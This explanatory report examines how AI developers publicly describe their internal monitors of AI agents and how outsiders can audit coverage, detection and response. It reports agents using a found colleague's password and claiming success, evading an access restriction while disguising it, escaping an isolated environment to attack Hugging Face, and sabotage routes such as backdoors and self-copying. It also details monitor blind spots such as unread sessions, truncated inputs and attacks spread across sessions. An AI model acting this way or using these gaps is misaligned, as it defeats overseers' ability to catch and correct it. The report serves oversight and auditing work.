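# Public descriptions of closed AI monitoring systems: what they can show, and how outsiders check the rest

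## What an AI monitoring system does and what companies publish about it

An AI monitor reads records of what an AI model or agent does, scores them for signs of harm, and then blocks some of the activity or passes it to people. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools to run commands, edit files or search the web. Some monitors look for misuse, where the person giving the instructions wants something harmful, such as help with a cyberattack. Others look for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deceiving its user, cheating on a test or entering a system without authorisation.

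Companies now run agents on their own code and research, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes monitors as the main oversight of those agents. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each published an account of how they watch their internal agents, and Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) compares the three. Such accounts usually leave out the implementation, meaning the running monitor's code, prompts, model weights, thresholds and settings, so an outsider who wants to know whether the monitor works has to start from what is published.

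### One session, from log to response

Suppose an engineer at an AI company asks a coding agent to repair a failing software test. The agent lacks permission to edit one of the files it needs to change. It finds a colleague's password in a settings folder, logs in with it, and makes the edit. It then reports that the test now passes, and the engineer sees that it does and moves on to other work.

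Whether anyone learns about the password depends first on the log. The company's software records the engineer's request, the agent's messages, the commands it ran and their output, and often the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. For sensitive work, OpenAI also compares the conversation with network logs and other system records, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* (2026). These records give the company evidence that does not depend on the agent's own account. A company can choose not to publish which fields it logs, how long it stores them and which tools leave no record.

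The system then selects what to read. A capable model costs money each time it reads a session, so companies sample or filter. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on a personal blog, lists Anthropic's sampling rates, which vary with the kind of traffic. One monitor reads every output from common agent tools that includes extended reasoning, but it is given only what the model wrote, not the request. A second monitor, built on a newer model, is given both. It reads 25% of the consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use, and about 0.02% of everything else. The login with the borrowed password would probably count as a consequential tool call, so the second monitor would read it about one time in four. If a session contains several such calls, the chance that the monitor reads at least one of them is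 higher.

OpenAI instead filters first with activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity while it works. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. It also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag because, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports, the company is still finding out whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Runs of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the newest models skip the probes and go straight to that layer, as does the internal traffic of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A company can also withhold its exact selection rule, even when it publishes the percentages.

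Next, the system scores the record, usually by having a language model judge it against written instructions. OpenAI's reviewer checks the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. Anthropic uses weaker models to monitor stronger ones, according to Diario TI. Suppose the reviewer gives the session with the password a score of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. The company can keep the instructions behind that score private, along with the reviewer model's weights and any examples used to tune it.

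The monitor flags a session when its score reaches a set threshold. A session that scores between 0.6 and 0.8 is flagged at a threshold of 0.6, but at 0.8 it passes and probably no one reviews it. A lower threshold catches more harmful sessions but also sends more harmless ones to reviewers. A company can describe everything else about its monitor without publishing the threshold.

Another automated system often reviews the flagged sessions first. At OpenAI, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened, reads the available transcripts of the monitored agent's earlier work, and can run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. According to rud.is, Anthropic's second stage filters out false positives and leaves about 50 agent records a week for its researchers to read. A company can choose not to disclose what guidance its reviewers receive, how many reviewers it has, or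 how far behind they are.

Finally, someone acts on the alert. In the example, a security team might cancel the password, undo the edit and investigate why the agent acted as if it were allowed to log in as somebody else. OpenAI's high-priority alerts typically reach its security and training staff within 15 minutes, NDTV Profit reports, and some critical alerts pause the work automatically. False alarms make it impractical to run alerts around the clock for all work, so only alerts from frontier training can reach a responder at any hour, while other work triggers alerts only in office hours or not at all, according to Diario TI. The company may withhold the list of events that trigger a pause.

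Most of this monitoring is asynchronous, meaning that the agent keeps working while the monitor reads, so the agent has already used the password by the time the monitor flags it. OpenAI's October 2026 system works this way. So did the one it described in March 2026, which read sessions only after they had ended, according to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026). A blocking monitor would hold the login until it had finished checking it, but this also slows down every harmless action.

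Companies have reasons for keeping parts of each step secret, chiefly that attackers, competitors and the monitored models could all make use of them.

### Coverage, detection rate and false-alarm rate

Three easily confused rates describe how well a monitor reads and flags sessions. In a hypothetical week with 1,000 agent sessions, 20 are harmful, and the monitor reads 500 of the 1,000.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
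|---|---|---|---|
| Read and flagged | 8 | 49 | 57 |
| Read, not flagged | 2 | 441 | 443 |
| Not read | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| All sessions | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Coverage is the share of a stated body of activity that the monitor reads. If it reads 500 of 1,000 sessions, coverage is 50%. The detection rate is the share of harmful cases that the monitor flags, counting only the cases it reads. If it reads 10 harmful sessions and flags 8, the detection rate is 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, again counting only those it reads. If it flags 49 of the other 490 sessions it reads, all harmless, the false-alarm rate is 10%.

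The monitor's detection rate was 80%, but it caught only 8 of the week's 20 harmful sessions (40%) because it never read 10 of them. The result could be worse with the same three percentages: if 15 of the harmful sessions had been in the unread half, the monitor would have read 5 and flagged 4, or 20% of the harmful sessions. Harmless sessions are so much more common than harmful ones that, even with a false-alarm rate of 10%, 49 of the 57 sessions sent to reviewers contained nothing wrong.

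monika_j and Hobbhahn keep the first two apart for this reason. In their list of claims that an independent evaluator should test, one claim holds that monitors run across all of a company's internal uses of its agents, and a separate one holds that they would detect a serious case if it occurred. Google DeepMind's plan measures a monitor by coverage, detection and response time, Diario TI reports, which adds the question of whether anyone acts soon enough to matter.

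The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, shows that a monitoring system can miss an attack simply because it doesn't cover the activity. According to Diario TI, the attack began during internal cybersecurity evaluations in which OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misbehaviour. The quality of the monitors therefore made no difference. OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour through its strengthened system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left their isolated environment. The replay is the company's own reconstruction of a single known case, so it can't establish a detection rate.

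Nobody can fill in the whole table for real traffic. The company can count the sessions it read and the ones it flagged, and reviewers can sort the flagged ones into harmful and harmless. The 2 and the 10 in the left-hand column stay unknown because nobody looked at those sessions closely. Testers therefore run seeded tests, in which they give the monitor known harmful and known harmless cases and count how many of each it flags. OpenAI tests its monitors with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Diario TI observes that OpenAI's October description gives no figures for detection rates.

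### What counts as a public specification

A public specification describes what a closed monitor is for, what it reads and how it responds, but leaves out what someone would need to build or run it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) is a clear example. It describes the monitor's layers in order, then the human response, and also covers what the monitors have found and how the company tests them.

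Several other kinds of document look similar but serve different purposes. A design proposal describes a monitor that someone could build but that is not yet running, so readers can judge whether the idea is sound but cannot ask about a working system. A single document can also cover both proposed and running systems. Google DeepMind published its plan for controlling agents in June 2026, and its vice-president for security, John Flynn, told Fortune that part of the plan was already in production. Diario TI, which relays the remark, adds that the company does not specify which measures those are, so readers cannot tell which parts of the plan are running and which are only intended.

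A system card is a developer's report on a model. One card from Anthropic covers child safety, political even-handedness, malicious use of coding agents and resistance to prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in material that an agent reads). These results show how the model behaves in tests. A model can do well on all of them even if the monitor that watches it in daily use reads very little. Test results and evidence from monitoring are sometimes used together. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment among the company's ways of measuring a model, along with fixed tests and adversarial audits.

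A safety case goes further than either. It is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its steps might be that an agent could do serious damage only by stealing credentials, that the monitor would flag such a theft, and that staff would respond before the damage was done. A public specification could supply a premise for the second step by stating what the monitor looks for, but the case would still need test results to show how often the monitor finds it.

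Releasing source code or weights, unlike publishing a description, lets outsiders run the monitor on their own cases and count what it flags without the company's help. Code released without the prompts and thresholds lets them do only part of this.

Companies therefore disclose widely varying amounts about their monitoring. The least detailed disclosures state a purpose, for example that a company monitors its agents so that staff can step in before an incident grows. More detailed ones add the order of the steps, the kinds of activity in scope, the sampling rates and response times, then test results with the method behind them. The next level adds the monitor's instructions and thresholds, and the fullest disclosure includes all the code and weights. Companies do not release these details in that order. OpenAI has published response times and a layer-by-layer outline but no detection rates.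 Anthropic gives precise sampling rates for each type of traffic, but its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes expanded coverage as reaching "most other forms" of internal agent use, which nobody can convert to a percentage.

A report can also have a longer version for some readers and a shorter, redacted one for the rest. Redaction means removing information from a report before publication, at the company's request or by a stated rule. For example, a risk report from Anthropic has sections on monitoring its coding agent and on the company's response, and its table of contents also lists an appendix marked only as redacted.

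### Three readers and their decisions

Outsiders use public specifications to make different decisions, so a description that works well for one reader may be nearly useless to another.

Members of the public have to decide how far to believe a company that says it monitors its agents, and perhaps whether to press for laws that require more. They can read what the company publishes and what journalists add, but they cannot test the monitor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that publication alone cannot give people well-founded trust in the most advanced systems, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. The paper makes a case for auditors, and some of the people who wrote it work as auditors, but its argument fits monitors well, since a layperson who knew that a monitor's threshold was 0.6 would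 not know whether that was a good one.

A business or government partner only has to decide whether to let the company's agents into its own systems, on what terms, and with which extra safeguards. The description of the internal monitor can mislead a partner about the version that OpenAI runs for selected outside customers. NDTV Profit reports that this version does not routinely pass flagged cases to OpenAI's own reviewers. Where the product supports it, the system pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review, and enterprise customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams. According to Diario TI, the system covers only some kinds of request, and promises not to retain customer data can limit what it can check. A bank using this version would have to arrange for its own staff to respond when an agent went wrong in its network, but might expect OpenAI to call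 if it had read only about 15-minute alerts to OpenAI's staff. Unlike the public, a partner can at least raise these questions when negotiating a contract.

An auditor decides whether the evidence supports the company's claims strongly enough to issue a conclusion that others will rely on. Brundage and colleagues divide this work into verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which measures or analyses a system's properties. For a monitor, verification might check the claim that it reads all internal Codex traffic, while evaluation would measure how much of the harm in that traffic it flags. The public specification gives the auditor an initial list of claims, but the rest of the audit depends on what the auditor can access.

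An auditor with black-box access can send inputs to the monitor and see its outputs, but not its implementation. In a supervised inspection, outsiders examine the implementation under confidentiality, usually on the company's premises or devices. In the summer of 2026, the safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitor in this way. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers on site, where they used company devices that stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary. An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's, and can watch training and speak with staff. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that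 the companies still largely set the terms.

Auditors also have to tell their own readers how much the redactions matter. METR states at the start of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers four AI companies, that except where the report notes otherwise, the companies withheld nothing further that was important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR can use this statement to judge how much the redactions matter without seeing the withheld pages. An auditor who has read all the code may still not know whether the same code is running a week later. Attestation is meant to address this by providing cryptographic or hardware evidence that a particular program ran.

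## What each part of a public description lets a reader check

A good public description of a monitor states the harms it should catch, the data it reads, its coverage, how it scores cases, who reviews them and how fast, how it performed and on what test, its known gaps, and the version and date that all of this applies to. Each item lets a reader infer something about the monitor and gives a later tester or auditor something to check.

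OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents gives figures for several of the eight parts. According to IT Brief UK, GPT-5.4 Thinking reviews sessions within 30 minutes of their completion. In five months, the system reviewed tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. Less than 0.1% of traffic went unmonitored.

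### Harms and data

Evaluators can count what a monitor misses only after someone has defined what it should catch. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, therefore starts with requirements. A developer turns a rule, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks, into a requirement that the safeguards prevent such use. It then specifies the attackers it is considering and what it assumes about them. The institute wrote for safeguards against misuse, but the same step works for a monitor of the model's own behaviour. A company could require its monitor to flag any use of a password that the task did not grant, on the assumption that the agent isn't trying to hide. If the monitor fails only against agents that hide, the company's claim still holds, but readers can see that it doesn't cover those agents.

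OpenAI's monitor looks for behaviour that conflicts with the user's intent or with the company's security and compliance rules. From this description, outsiders can write clear test cases, such as an agent that copies private files to a public website, but not borderline ones, because they haven't seen the rules.

The severity levels raise the same difficulty. OpenAI reserves the highest level for rare cases such as coherent scheming, in which a model steadily pursues a hidden aim. In one session it describes, an agent got an "Access is denied" error, tried several ways around it and disguised what it was doing before switching to an approach that respected the restriction. If OpenAI rates sessions like that as moderate, it could report zero cases at the highest level despite a good deal of evasive behaviour.

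Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6* names harms more narrowly. It assesses the risk that the model's own actions contribute to a catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the eight routes the report considers, including backdoors in code, poisoned training data for later models, and a model that copies itself out of the company. A tester could write test cases for each route to find out which ones the monitor handles badly.

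The data a monitor reads limits what it can catch. OpenAI's monitor gets the whole conversation: the user's and developer's messages, the agent's replies and reasoning, its tool calls and their output. A reader can infer that the monitor can compare what the user asked for with what the agent did. If OpenAI had written only that the monitor "analyses agent activity", a reader couldn't infer this, because the phrase would also fit a monitor that reads only final answers.

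A list of the fields a monitor receives lets a tester check whether it uses a given field. The tester takes a session in which the only sign of trouble is in that field, such as the output of a command, and makes a second copy with the field removed. If the monitor gives both copies the same score, it isn't using the field. The list also shows what information the monitor doesn't receive. For example, a full conversation history doesn't include the effects of a script that the agent schedules to run the next day, unless some other log records them.

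### Coverage and its denominator

OpenAI's figure of 99.9% is a share of its internal coding traffic. It is unclear what OpenAI counted, and a share of sessions can differ a lot from a share of commands. If OpenAI counted sessions and "tens of millions" means 20 million, the remaining 0.1% is 20,000 unread sessions. These are not a random sample, because OpenAI writes that the gap is mainly in bespoke and local setups, where an engineer has arranged something unusual. OpenAI also has to know how much activity it isn't monitoring, which is hard if a local setup leaves no central record. Outside inspectors later made their own estimate of OpenAI's coverage.

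The activity that a coverage figure counts can matter more than the percentage. Even monitoring nearly all ordinary coding work would not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because it began in evaluations, which are not part of that work.

Anthropic's appendix on monitoring shows how far two honest descriptions of the same coverage can differ. Anthropic first writes that automated monitoring covers "a large majority" of internal use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Some pages later, it reports that a supervising model runs on at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees. The "large majority" therefore seems to be a share of employees rather than of their actions. If the remaining employees use Claude Code about as much as everyone else, the supervising model could be directly checking as few as 9% of all edits and commands.

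The supervisor reads more than the actions that trigger a check, because at each check it also analyses the other actions in the session. Suppose that each action has an independent 10% chance of triggering a check, and that the supervisor then reads everything up to that point. In a session of 20 actions, the supervisor reads the first action if there is at least one check, which has a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The last action has only a 10% chance of being read. Harm early in a long session would therefore be much more likely to be found than harm at the end. Anthropic doesn't state how it picks the actions to check, so a reader can't tell whether this calculation applies, but an auditor would know to ask how they are picked.

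The employees the monitor doesn't cover aren't a random sample. Anthropic says a fairly small minority opted out, for example because they use Claude Code with user data that needs privacy protections the monitor can't yet provide. So some of the unmonitored work involves sensitive data.

With a stated denominator, an auditor can count the same activity independently, for instance from billing or server records, and compare the total with the monitor's log. "We monitor our agents extensively" gives an auditor no total to compare. (Whether a company is wise to publish its coverage is a separate question, since an attacker or a model could use the figure too.)

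### Scoring, review and speed

OpenAI names the scoring model and says that it assigns each problem a category and a severity. Readers can infer that the monitor, unlike a list of suspicious keywords, can follow a long technical session. They can also infer that the monitor may come from the same model family as some of the agents it watches, and so may share their blind spots. A tester could look for shared blind spots by giving the same cases to a monitor from another developer.

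The number of alerts is harder to interpret. About 1,000 alerts in tens of millions of sessions is at most one per 10,000 sessions. Many came from OpenAI's red team, staff who deliberately try to provoke or imitate misbehaviour, and the published figures don't show how many came from ordinary work. The red team's cases could have been the most useful part of the account if OpenAI had published how many attempts the team made and how many the monitor flagged, because readers would then have had a detection rate.

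Alert counts from two companies aren't comparable unless both counted at the same stage. Anthropic reports on the order of 10,000 positives a week, which is the supervisor's raw output. A classifier then removes common kinds of false positive, another tool summarises what is left, and a researcher reads the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week. OpenAI reports 1,000 alerts over five months, or about 45 a week, but counts only those it escalated to its safety oversight and security response teams. The roughly 200-fold gap therefore doesn't measure a difference in how often the two companies' agents misbehave.

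A reader can infer from Anthropic's numbers that people see very little of what the supervisor flags. A researcher who reads 20 of 10,000 transcripts sees 0.2% of them and relies on the classifier and the summaries for the rest. The appendix gives no time limit for any of this.

The 30 minutes OpenAI gives is the time its automated monitor takes after a session ends. Suppose an agent copies a confidential file at 10:00, in a session that runs until 14:00. The monitor may not finish until 14:30, and only then can a person open the case. A company could truthfully describe this as "review within 30 minutes" even though nobody had looked at the copying four and a half hours after it happened. To know how long harm can continue, a reader needs the time from the harmful act to the human response. An auditor can measure this by staging a harmless imitation of an incident and timing the response.

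### Performance, and on what test

Anthropic's appendix gives four detection rates for its supervisor, with the size and origin of each test set:

| Test cases | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic sessions with subtle attacks | 187 | 91% |
| Simple attack sessions from the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% |
| Attack sessions from researchers linked to Apollo Research, a safety organisation | 46 | 98% |
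| Real sessions edited by hand to include an attack | 5 | 100% |

The number of cases behind each rate lets a reader judge how strong the evidence is. The most realistic of the four tests provides the weakest evidence because it has only five cases, and a monitor that catches only 55% of attacks would still flag all five about one time in twenty. With 37 cases, a monitor would have to catch about 92% of attacks to have the same chance of a perfect score.

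Older models generated parts of the first two test sets, and the people who edited the real sessions did not keep revising them until they got past a monitor, so the results are better evidence about clumsy attacks than about an attacker who knows the supervisor and adapts to it. Anthropic calls this an early pilot evaluation.

Anthropic also discloses that it tested the supervisor without the classifier that comes after it. The supervisor's 91% detection rate could therefore apply to the whole system only if the classifier never discarded a real attack. If the supervisor flags 91 of 100 attacks and the classifier wrongly discards a fifth of those, about 73 remain for the next stage. The appendix also doesn't give a false-alarm rate. A high detection rate means little without one, because a monitor that flags everything catches every attack.

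OpenAI reports that its monitor got a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes, but says the test is easier for the monitor than real work in several respects. It also says it can't yet measure with confidence how much the monitor misses in real traffic.

It offers another piece of evidence, which sounds stronger than it is: the monitor flagged every interaction that employees separately reported. This would be a good estimate of the detection rate if the cases that employees notice were a fair sample of all harmful cases. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way. They mark the fish from a first catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks, but the method fails if some fish are easier to catch both times. Some misbehaviour is easier for everyone to notice, people and monitors alike. An invented example shows how large the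 error can be:

| | Conspicuous | Subtle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful sessions | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Flagged by the monitor | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Reported by employees | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Reported and flagged | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Here the monitor flags all 20 reported sessions and yet catches only 80 of 200, a detection rate of 40%.

IT Brief UK doesn't say how many reports employees made, and flagging all of five would be much weaker evidence than flagging all of 500. The evidence would also be weaker if OpenAI had used any of the reported cases to improve the monitor before checking it against them. OpenAI adds that the monitor found incidents that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. This counts in the monitor's favour, but it also means that employees' reports miss some of what goes wrong, so matching them is an easy test. The claim is most useful for ruling out a badly broken monitor,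 because failing to flag something that a busy engineer had spotted would have been alarming.

### Gaps, versions and dates

Admitted gaps are usually more credible than boasts, because companies have little reason to invent weaknesses, and they can help an auditor plan what to check. Anthropic admits several. Most of its Claude Code users approve code changes and simple commands automatically, which weakens human review as a safeguard. The monitors on its most common autonomous coding agents were not aimed at the eight sabotage routes and had not been tested on them. Anthropic had also not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations catch a misaligned model, and it warns that they may not reliably catch subtle cases.

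If a description mentions no gaps, readers can't tell whether the company found none or never looked.

Descriptions also go out of date. METR (2026) wrote separate reviews of the 11 February and 3 March versions of Anthropic's report and explained in an appendix how the reviews differed. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to resemble the March version. Someone who cites "Anthropic's Opus 4.6 report" without a date could therefore mean either version.

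The monitors change too. The sampling rates in Anthropic's August report differ from those in the Opus 4.6 appendix, and detection rates from the earlier tests may not apply to the later monitors.

OpenAI's 30-minute figure applies to the latest version of its system, which implies that there were earlier ones, but the 1,000 alerts come from all five months. Readers can't tell how many of those alerts came from the monitor that OpenAI describes. A version number beside each result would show this, and would let an auditor confirm that the tested version is the one in use. Because new ways around a safeguard can appear after a test, the AI Security Institute asks developers to plan regular reassessments.

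### How much developers disclose

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed different kinds of information, so neither account works as a complete model for other companies.

| Part | OpenAI, March 2026 | Anthropic, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harms | Broad definition, severity levels | Eight named routes to catastrophe |
| Data read | List of message types | Actions in the session, without a list of fields |
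| Coverage | Share of coding traffic | Share of employees, and of edits and commands |
| Scoring | Model named, categories and severity | Model named for each stage |
| Review | Teams named, time for automated reading | Number of transcripts read, no time |
| Performance | One perfect test score, misses in real traffic unmeasured | Four detection rates with test sizes |
| Gaps | Local setups, hard-to-see behaviour | Untested stages, weak human approval |
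| Version and date | Current model, five-month total | Models named, dated versions of the report |

A description can give readers enough information even if its argument is weak. METR graded the information behind Anthropic's claims separately from the reasoning. Anthropic's main conclusion was that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions is very low but not negligible. METR found the information sufficient for this conclusion but found significant issues with the analysis. It still agreed with the conclusion, partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

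Most developers publish much less. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, collected public information on 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The developers of 25 agents disclosed no internal safety results, and the researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23. They couldn't tell whether anyone monitors individual runs of many of the agents that businesses use to automate their work. The index leaves out agents that companies use only internally, so it doesn't show how often developers publish accounts like OpenAI's. It uses "none" when something is confirmed to be absent and "none found" when the researchers only failed to find public information. The same distinction would suit a monitor's description well.

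*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before, although the new edition replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter. The average for "post-deployment monitoring" was 43%. OpenAI scored 71%, Anthropic 57%, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI zero.

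Readers can learn little from those scores about monitors in the sense used here. The seven questions in the category concern rewards for finding flaws, rules for disclosing them, legal protection for researchers, reports of security and misuse incidents, work with governments, and user feedback. None concerns a monitor's coverage or detection rate, so a company could score 100% without publishing any figures about its monitor. A more relevant question in the index is whether developers publish evaluations of how well the safeguards in their models work. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI did, and no company published enough for outsiders to reproduce the results. Both indexes closed before the 2026 accounts appeared, so they may understate what the leading companies now disclose.

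### One invented monitor, described twice

Suppose a company publishes this about the monitor on its internal coding agents:

> We continuously monitor our AI agents for unsafe behaviour using advanced techniques. Our system detects the vast majority of serious incidents, and our expert teams respond rapidly.

No test result could show either sentence to be false. The company decides what counts as unsafe, serious and rapid, and "the vast majority" has no denominator. The same company could have published eight sentences about the same monitor:

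1. The monitor should flag three things: use of a password that the task did not grant, deletion of logs, and transfer of company data to outside addresses.
2. It reads the user's request, the agent's messages and reasoning, and every command with its output, one session at a time.
3. In August 2026 it read 940,000 of the 1,000,000 sessions on our central agent server; sessions on employees' own machines are in neither number.
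4. After each session ends, a language model scores it for each of the three harms, and any score above a threshold, which we do not publish, sends the session to a person.
5. Security staff open 95% of flagged sessions within four hours of the end of the session, at any time of day.
6. In a test by a team that did not build the monitor, it flagged 246 of 300 harmful sessions, and 40 of 4,000 real sessions that reviewers had judged harmless.
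7. Forty of those 300 cases were parts of an attack spread over several sessions, and the monitor flagged only nine of them.
8. All of this describes version 3.2, which we have used since 1 August 2026 and tested on 10 August.

From the public description alone, a reader can learn that the monitor reads 94% of sessions on the central server, detects 82% of the test cases and has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Excluding the 40 cases from attacks spread across sessions, it flagged 237 of 260 (91%), so its main weakness is that it reads each session separately. If real harm resembles the test cases and is as common in unread sessions as in read ones, the monitor flags about 77% of the harmful sessions on the server (0.94 × 0.82). A reader still can't tell what happens on employees' own machines.

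A reader can also check the sentences against one another. A false-alarm rate of 1% on 940,000 sessions means roughly 9,400 false alarms a month. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 780 hours, the work of five full-time reviewers, whose shifts would have to cover nights and weekends to meet the four-hour target. If the company turned out to have only two reviewers, a reader would have reason to doubt the fifth sentence.

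An auditor could go further by comparing the server's session count with the figure of one million in the third sentence, planting a test session at three in the morning to time the response, or repeating the test with new cases. These checks would not require the company to publish its threshold, its instructions to the scoring model or any code.

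## Why the same description fits both good and bad implementations

Many programs can match the same description of a monitor, even a detailed one. Some would catch nearly all the harm in a company's traffic, and others would miss a third or more. An outsider who has only the description can't tell which kind the company runs.

### One sentence, two monitors

Suppose a company writes that "internal sessions are reviewed by a language model and serious cases go to a human". A harmful session reaches a person only if the monitor reads it, flags it, and a later stage doesn't discard the flag as a false alarm. The share of harmful sessions that reach a person is therefore coverage × detection rate × share of flags escalated. Two monitors could both answer to the company's sentence:

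| | Monitor A | Monitor B |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.999 | 0.80 |
| Detection rate | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Share of flags escalated | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Harmful sessions that reach a person | 94% | 65% |

Out of 1,000 harmful sessions, monitor A misses about 60 and monitor B about 350. None of B's three figures looks alarming alone, but the losses compound. The same description would also fit a monitor whose language model reviews 5% of sessions, since it omits the share reviewed.

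The formula works only if each factor describes harmful sessions, which a company's overall figures may not. For example, a second stage that discards 90% of all flags may be working well if the flags it discards are false alarms.

A product of shares can't be larger than its smallest factor, so one good figure only sets an upper limit on the result. OpenAI's claim to monitor all but 0.1% of its internal coding traffic would be compatible with a detection rate of 50% and an escalation share of 80%, which would mean that only about 40% of harmful sessions reach a person. A bad figure is more informative because it sets a lower limit on how many sessions are missed. If a monitor reads 80% of harmful sessions, at least a fifth of them will never reach a reviewer.

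With all three figures, a company could also see what to fix. Raising monitor B's coverage to A's level would improve B's result from 65% to 81%. Matching A's escalation share instead would improve it to 71%, and matching A's detection rate would improve it to 68%.

### Where the difference hides

Most of the choices that separate a good monitor from a bad one are too small to appear in a public description. Each row below gives two choices that fit the company's sentence equally well.

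| Detail | Better choice | Worse choice |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Read every session | Read four sessions in five |
| Truncated inputs | Split a long session and read every part | Read the beginning and drop the rest |
| Threshold | Flag scores of 0.6 and above | Flag scores of 0.8 and above |
| Prompt wording | Ask about any password the task did not grant | Ask about "stolen" passwords |
| Failed jobs | Retry, then alert an engineer | Record the session as harmless |
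| Unlisted tools | Block a new tool until its logs reach the monitor | Let it run and add the logs later |
| Changes after publication | Retest the monitor and update the text | Leave the text as it is |

Truncation and failed jobs are especially hard to notice because they may not lower the published coverage. A company could count every session it sends to the scoring model as read. Suppose a quarter of harmful sessions are too long for the model's input limit, and in half of these the harm falls in the part that the software drops. The model would then never receive the harmful part of one in eight harmful sessions, while the company reported full coverage.

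Prompt wording can matter just as much. A scoring model told to look for "stolen" passwords might not flag the agent that logged in as a colleague, because the agent had only found the password in a settings folder.

An honest company can publish a description that fits a bad implementation. The people who write the description may not know that some monitoring jobs fail silently, or that a colleague shortened the inputs last month to save money. So even a reader who fully trusts the company's good faith doesn't know whether its monitor is implemented well.

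### What a text leaves out

Attempts to reproduce machine-learning papers give a measure of how often a written description is enough to rebuild what it describes. In *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, Raff (2019) reports trying to implement 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without looking at the original code. He generally counted a paper as reproduced if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims, with some allowance for small numerical differences. He succeeded with 162 papers (63.5%). These papers were written to explain a method to other specialists, so a company's public account of its monitor would probably be harder to rebuild from.

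Raff didn't record why each attempt failed, but he recalls the main reasons: ambiguous notation, missing steps or settings, and mathematics left for the reader to derive. Sometimes he believed he had built exactly what the paper described, but an unstated "minor" detail still made a big difference to the results. A monitor's threshold is one such detail. Papers that specified their settings were more likely to be reproducible. Papers that outlined their algorithm in terse, high-level steps did poorly, and published accounts of monitors mostly resemble those outlines.

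Raff also sent questions about 50 papers to their authors. He reproduced 22 of the 26 papers whose authors replied, but only 1 of the other 24. He points out that a reply may also have motivated him to keep trying. Still, the gap is large enough to suggest that many of the papers left out information their authors could supply by email. Readers of a monitor's description usually can't ask its engineers for missing information.

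One person made all 255 attempts to reproduce results, choosing papers that interested him, and some covered well-known algorithms that lecture notes also explained. His success rate could be quite different from another researcher's. When an attempt failed, he rarely suspected that the original results were false. Similarly, if outsiders built a poor monitor from a company's description, they would learn that the description was incomplete, but not that the company's own monitor was poor.

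Researchers still withhold code. *Position* (2026), a paper on making machine-learning results easier to verify, describes unreleased code or data as the more prominent obstacle to reproducing them.

### Exact specifications and different programs

Ince, Hatton and Graham-Cumming argue in *The case for open computer programs* (2012) that a more precise description would not guarantee a correct implementation. Ordinary language is ambiguous even when people write it carefully, so two programmers can turn the same sentence into different code. Even with a perfect description, programmers would still make mistakes, at a rate that Ince and colleagues put at one to ten per thousand lines of code.

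They cite a comparison of nine commercial packages for processing seismic data, the recordings that geologists use to look for oil and gas. Different companies had developed the packages independently, but all nine used the same programming language, received the same data and implemented the same algorithms, which had an unambiguous mathematical specification. The data passed through 14 stages, each working on the output of the one before. The packages' results agreed to six significant figures at the start, but to only one or two by the end. Software errors seem to have been the main cause, because agreement improved considerably once the developers corrected mistakes the comparison had revealed.

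A monitor is also a chain of stages, but its specification is much looser than the one those nine companies followed. For example, an instruction to flag "serious" cases has no mathematical definition.

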